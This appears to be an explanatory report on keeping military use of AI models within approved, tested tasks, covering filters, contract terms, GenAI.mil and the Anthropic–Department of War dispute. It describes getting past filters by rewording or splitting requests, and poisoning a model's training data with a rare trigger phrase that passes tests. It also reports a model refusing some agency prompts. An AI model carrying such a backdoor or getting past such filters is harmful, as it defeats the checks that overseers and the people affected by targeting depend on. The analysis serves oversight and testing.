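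To check whether staff use the model only for approved tasks, reviewers could draw a random sample of conversations, sort them by task and compare the tasks with the register of approved uses. In a sample of 299, a task that makes up 1 percent of conversations has a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once. But if staff hold a million conversations a day and one in 10,000 concerns a target, a sample of 299 from that day has a 97 percent chance of missing all 100 of those conversations. Reviewers would therefore also have to search the logs for coordinates, weapon names and other signs of targeting work.

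### Technical limits

Engineers can make some unapproved uses difficult or impossible.

| Limit | What it stops | How the use can widen anyway | What would show that it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted tools and data | The model can't open the target database or send an order | A user copies text in and out by hand | Testers fail to reach any forbidden tool or file through the model |
| Restricted users | People without the right job or training can't log in | An approved user asks for something new | Log-ins match the training register, and sampled requests match the approved task |
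| Fixed version | The vendor can't change the model unannounced | Staff change the instructions, files or software around it | The whole configuration, including instructions, matches the approved one |
| Task-specific interface | Users can't make free-form requests | A user disguises one task as another | Ordinary staff fail to get a target ranking out of it |
| Refusals and filters | The model or a separate program blocks listed requests | A user rewords a request or splits it into harmless parts | Testers fail to get through even after many attempts |

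In the maintenance example, restricting the interface probably helps most. Mechanics would get an upload button instead of a chat box. The software would reject any file without a vehicle serial number, give the model a fixed instruction and accept only answers with four fields: vehicle, fault, part and urgency. A planner who uploaded a target file would get an error message. A determined planner could still give each depot a false serial number and use the "urgency" field as a ranking, but that misuse would have to be deliberate. Mechanics would lose the flexibility of a chat box, including for harmless questions.

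Filters are weaker than they appear from their scores. Suppose one request in 1,000 is forbidden, and a filter blocks 95 percent of forbidden requests and 1 percent of all others. Out of 100,000 requests, it blocks 95 forbidden ones and 999 legitimate ones, so only about 9 percent of its blocks are correct. Staff will soon learn to reword blocked requests to get their work done. If each rewording of a forbidden request has an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, someone who tries ten times succeeds about 40 percent of the time. A test that sends each forbidden request only once would not detect this weakness.

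Refusals trained into a model have a further drawback in military work, where whether a request is proper can depend on who makes it. Such refusals suit tasks that nobody should request. For example, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Anthropic has disabled its Claude models from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Ranking targets, by contrast, is a proper request from a planner but not from a mechanic, even if both use the same words. Permissions tied to a user's job can distinguish these requests much better than the model can.

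According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), Anthropic offers its cybersecurity model, Claude Mythos 5.2, on a government cloud only to American public-sector security teams that pass its verification programme and meet further conditions. Verifying a team's identity can't establish that the team will use the model only to find and fix flaws in its own systems.

### Contract terms and usage policies

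A provider can also forbid certain uses in its contract or usage policy. The best public evidence on how such terms work in military use comes from the lawsuits between Anthropic and the Department. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the usage policy for Claude's military customers "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see the Department's prompts. A safeguard in Claude Gov, the version for national security users, gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the safeguard can't block anything.

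A contract term mainly restrains people who want to comply, such as a contractor's lawyers or a programme manager. A use can widen if nobody tells the provider, or if the two sides read a term differently. For example, they may disagree about whether a weapon is fully autonomous when a model picks the target and an officer approves it after a two-second glance. To show that a term is being followed, somebody with a clearance and access to the logs would have to look for breaches and report how many they found. The risk scores might help, although they measure whether a prompt is harmful, which is different from whether it is approved.

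OpenAI also relies on contract terms. In a July 2026 statement, it said that its contracts with the Department do not allow mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems or high-stakes automated decisions (quoted in Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The last term could exclude much targeting, depending on how the parties define "high-stakes" and "automated".

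### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, which gives three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models, is the hardest case for all these methods. The Department opened it in December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini and later announced that it would add models from xAI and OpenAI. Staff can also build their own agents.

The Department authorised the platform for controlled unclassified information at Impact Level 5. In June 2025 Claude received the same kind of authorisation, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes as a cloud security certification. This authorisation concerns whether the system protects the data users put into it. It provides no evidence that a model summarises a log correctly or gives sound advice on the law of armed conflict, though a user who sees the word "authorised" could easily assume that it does.

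GenAI.mil is an unclassified system, which usefully limits what staff can do with it. Target files are usually secret, so staff may not enter them, and would have to move them between networks to do so. But many consequential tasks are unclassified, including much of maintenance, personnel and medical administration.

According to Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not rebut, the Department and cloud companies tested the security of a new Claude model and ran independent evaluations before it entered operational use. Evaluators gave the model prompts that mimicked real work and compared its answers with earlier baselines and human responses. Such evaluations are close to what a defined use requires, provided that the prompts cover the tasks users actually set. The order does not list those tasks or give any scores. As of early December 2026, the Department does not appear to have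 published an evaluation of any model on any named job for GenAI.mil.

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

The conflict between Anthropic and the Department began in the autumn of 2025, when they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic had an agreement with the Department worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the Department already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. During the discussions, the Department told Anthropic to drop every remaining restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

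In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive gave different reasons for objecting to the use of AI in fully autonomous weapons and in surveillance (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without a human, may one day prove critical to national defence, but that today's models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. His objection to surveillance was mainly about rights. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble those records into a picture of anyone's life.

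The Department objected to a supplier having any such say. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Secretary Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Department. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that the Department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to WFMD. If so, the two sides disagreed less about what the military would do than about whether a contract should forbid it. However, a spokesman's statement is easier to reverse than a contract, and Amodei argued that some surveillance is legal.

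Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department, said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a limit. No commander could rely on a weapon under those terms. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the two limits concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions. An offer of exceptions blurs that distinction, because someone has to decide whether to grant each one.

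Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. That afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that the Department would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The Department formally did so on 3 March, under two different laws. Its chief information officer then gave the Department's components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. In May the Department widened its list of AI suppliers, which reduced its dependence on any one company's terms.

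### Two court rulings

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, and the results differed.

| | Northern District of California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal test | Risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | Risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Result | For Anthropic | For the Department, by two votes to one |
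| Anthropic's limits | The military usage policy is a contract term, and Anthropic can't alter a deployed model | Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these have stopped tasks that government users requested |
| Reason for the designation | Retaliation for public criticism | Refusal of a contract term |

The two courts' descriptions of Claude are compatible. Anthropic can't access a model after delivery, but its training before delivery shapes what the model will refuse. In one known case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version in 2025, and the model refused some prompts. Anthropic then worked with the agency to make the model suitable for its mission. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) says that, to the company's knowledge, its two exceptions had not affected any government mission. That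 can be true despite the refusals, because the exceptions were contract terms and the refusals came from training.

Testers can deal with trained refusals fairly easily because the refusals are part of the configuration. A programme can run its approved tasks before fielding and count how many the model declines. Testing each model also addresses part of a memorandum in which Michael warned that Claude could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data. The California court found that deployed models are static and that Anthropic must train a complete replacement to change one. Drift in the wider sense remains possible, because staff may give a fixed model different work over time.

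A hidden change is harder to rule out, because ordinary tests could miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the Department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to block military functions, in a passage quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But tests could miss such a refusal in any supplier's model, and the government conceded in California that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" AI.

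National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the court also accepted the Department's choice of a "clean break" over a slow and costly system-by-system review of Claude's uses. The ruling may be sound law, but it suggests that the Department had no ready list of its uses of Claude and the evidence for each. A department that followed its own 2020 principle would already have most of that review on file.

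If training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, as the majority's reading suggests, any supplier that does so could face a designation, however good its motives. Seventeen former national security officials warned in October that this could discourage developers from building safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The risk seems real, though the Department can still ask for safeguards in its own specifications, and those safeguards would do what the buyer wants.

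The case was still open in early December 2026. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear it, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar panels three times since 2018. For now, the exclusion still applies to the Department and its contractors' work for it, but not to the rest of the government. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that Anthropic was among six companies that met administration officials on 3 December about the White House's voluntary AI accord.

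### Who sets the limits, and whether the model is good enough

The dispute mixed a question about authority with one about evidence. Who may decide what the military does with a model is a matter for law, contracts and elections, and doesn't depend on how well the model works. A company may decline to sell and a government may decline to buy. Amodei accepted that the Department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

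Neither court tried to determine whether Claude can reliably control a weapon, which is a question for testers. Anthropic knows how its models tend to fail but gave no failure rates in its public statements. The Department had run its own evaluations but published none that bear on autonomous weapons. Amodei wrote that the Department had not accepted an offer of joint research on reliability.

If Anthropic is right, a small trial could have shown it. Suppose the standard is at most one wrong target per 1,000 engagements, and the model gets one in 20 wrong. In 100 simulated engagements, it would make at least two mistakes about 96 percent of the time, compared with about 0.5 percent for a model that just met the standard. Testers with a good simulator could show in an afternoon that a poor model fails, but they would need about 3,000 engagements without a mistake to prove that a model meets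 the standard.

Neither side's contract language would have produced a defined use. "Any lawful use" permits everything the law allows, and Anthropic's version permitted the same, minus two areas. A defined use permits one tested task and excludes the rest until somebody tests them. Under either contract, a planner could have asked Claude to rank targets for an officer's approval without any evidence that it was good at the task. Maven used Claude to prioritise targets in Iran while the two limits were still in the usage policy, and they did not prevent this.

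Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, as saying that operational control belongs to the President and the Department, "not a tech company". On that view, the Department alone is responsible for keeping models within their tested uses.

### Foundation models in targeting

A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that developers adapt to many tasks. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue that debate about these models has focused on hypothetical help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and neglected their current use in intelligence, surveillance and targeting. They object that commercial models contain personal data scraped from the internet, which could help any army or armed group find people. They also argue that putting these models into military systems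 gives attackers new ways to compromise those systems. They conclude that it may be necessary to keep commercial foundation models separate from military systems.

The security argument against using a general-purpose model is strong, because nobody can inspect all of its training data. An attacker could plant web pages that teach the model to treat a particular phrase as a sign of a harmless building. If the phrase is rare, 10,000 ordinary test files may not contain it, so the model could still pass. A purpose-built model with a documented training set gives an attacker fewer opportunities to tamper with the data, though a supplier of labelled images could still do so. The large gains in model capability since 2024 do not make training data easier to inspect.

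The argument about personal data instead supports changing what models are trained on, which only developers can do. Even if the American military stopped using commercial models, the data would stay in them and other armies could still exploit it.

Separation alone also wouldn't make targeting reliable. Patriot used rules written by engineers and still shot down friendly aircraft. Maven's purpose-built image recognition did badly in snow, and the false entry for the school in Minab came from an old database. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker's case is most convincing where a general model identifies a person or building to attack and reviewers have no independent way to check the result, and weaker where the model only finds a passage in a file that an analyst then reads.

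### The cost of waiting

Hegseth's argument that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment" points the other way. It is sometimes right. Let b be the benefit of a week's use, d the weeks that a test would take, p the chance that the test would reveal a serious fault, and h the harm if that fault appeared in service instead. Fielding first is better if:

b × d > p × h

Suppose the maintenance summaries save 200 hours of work a week and a test takes six weeks, so waiting for the test would lose 1,200 hours. If there is a 10 percent chance of a fault that would waste 3,000 hours, the expected harm is only 300 hours, so the workshop should start using the summaries now and test them during use.

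For target ranking, the benefit could be larger, since a faster headquarters may save its own soldiers' lives. But h now includes people killed by mistake, and nobody has published an estimate of p. A small test is the obvious way to estimate it, so the argument for speed can justify keeping the test short but hardly skipping it. The test should include tired officers ranking targets at three in the morning, because waiting does more harm if they do it badly.

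The Department was willing to accept disruption for other reasons when it ordered Claude out of its systems during a war in which Maven was using it. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials planned to finish moving classified work about seven months after the designation. Each replacement model is a new configuration, so Claude's task scores do not apply to it. It is unclear how many of the tasks the Department retested after the change.

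### Broad access with testing by use

One compromise is to give most staff a general model for low-risk work and require a separate test for each use that could do serious harm. An advantage of broad access is that mechanics and clerks will find uses that no planning office would have thought of, and testers will be able to see from the logs which are worth testing properly.

The usual objection to a register of approved uses, that it can't keep pace with a tool that can do almost anything, applies to a register that lists every use separately but not to one that groups uses by the harm a mistake could do. Suppose staff invent 40 new uses a week and testers can assess five. If each use needs its own test, the backlog grows by 35 a week, or about 1,800 in a year, and people will stop waiting for approval. But if nine in ten new uses fall into a group that officials have already approved, such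 as drafting text that the author checks, only four a week need their own test, which is just within the testers' capacity.

Grouping uses works only if a strict rule covers any use not on the list. By default, staff could be allowed to use a model's answer as a draft, but not to put it into a target file, a medical record or a command to a machine. Narrower approvals, like the limited missions proposed for AI agents, could then permit those uses one at a time.

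These limits are weakest when people copy the model's text into other documents. Suppose a clerk asks for a summary of a long report, which is a low-risk use. An analyst copies two sentences of the summary into an assessment, and a week later a planner cites the assessment in a target file. Nobody knowingly breaks the rule, because by then the sentences look like the analyst's own. Labelling AI-written text would help if the label survived copying. Testers could check this by releasing 60 labelled passages into an exercise and searching the target files at the end. If several turned up there without their labels, the low-risk group would need stricter tests, or the planners would need to go back to the original reports.
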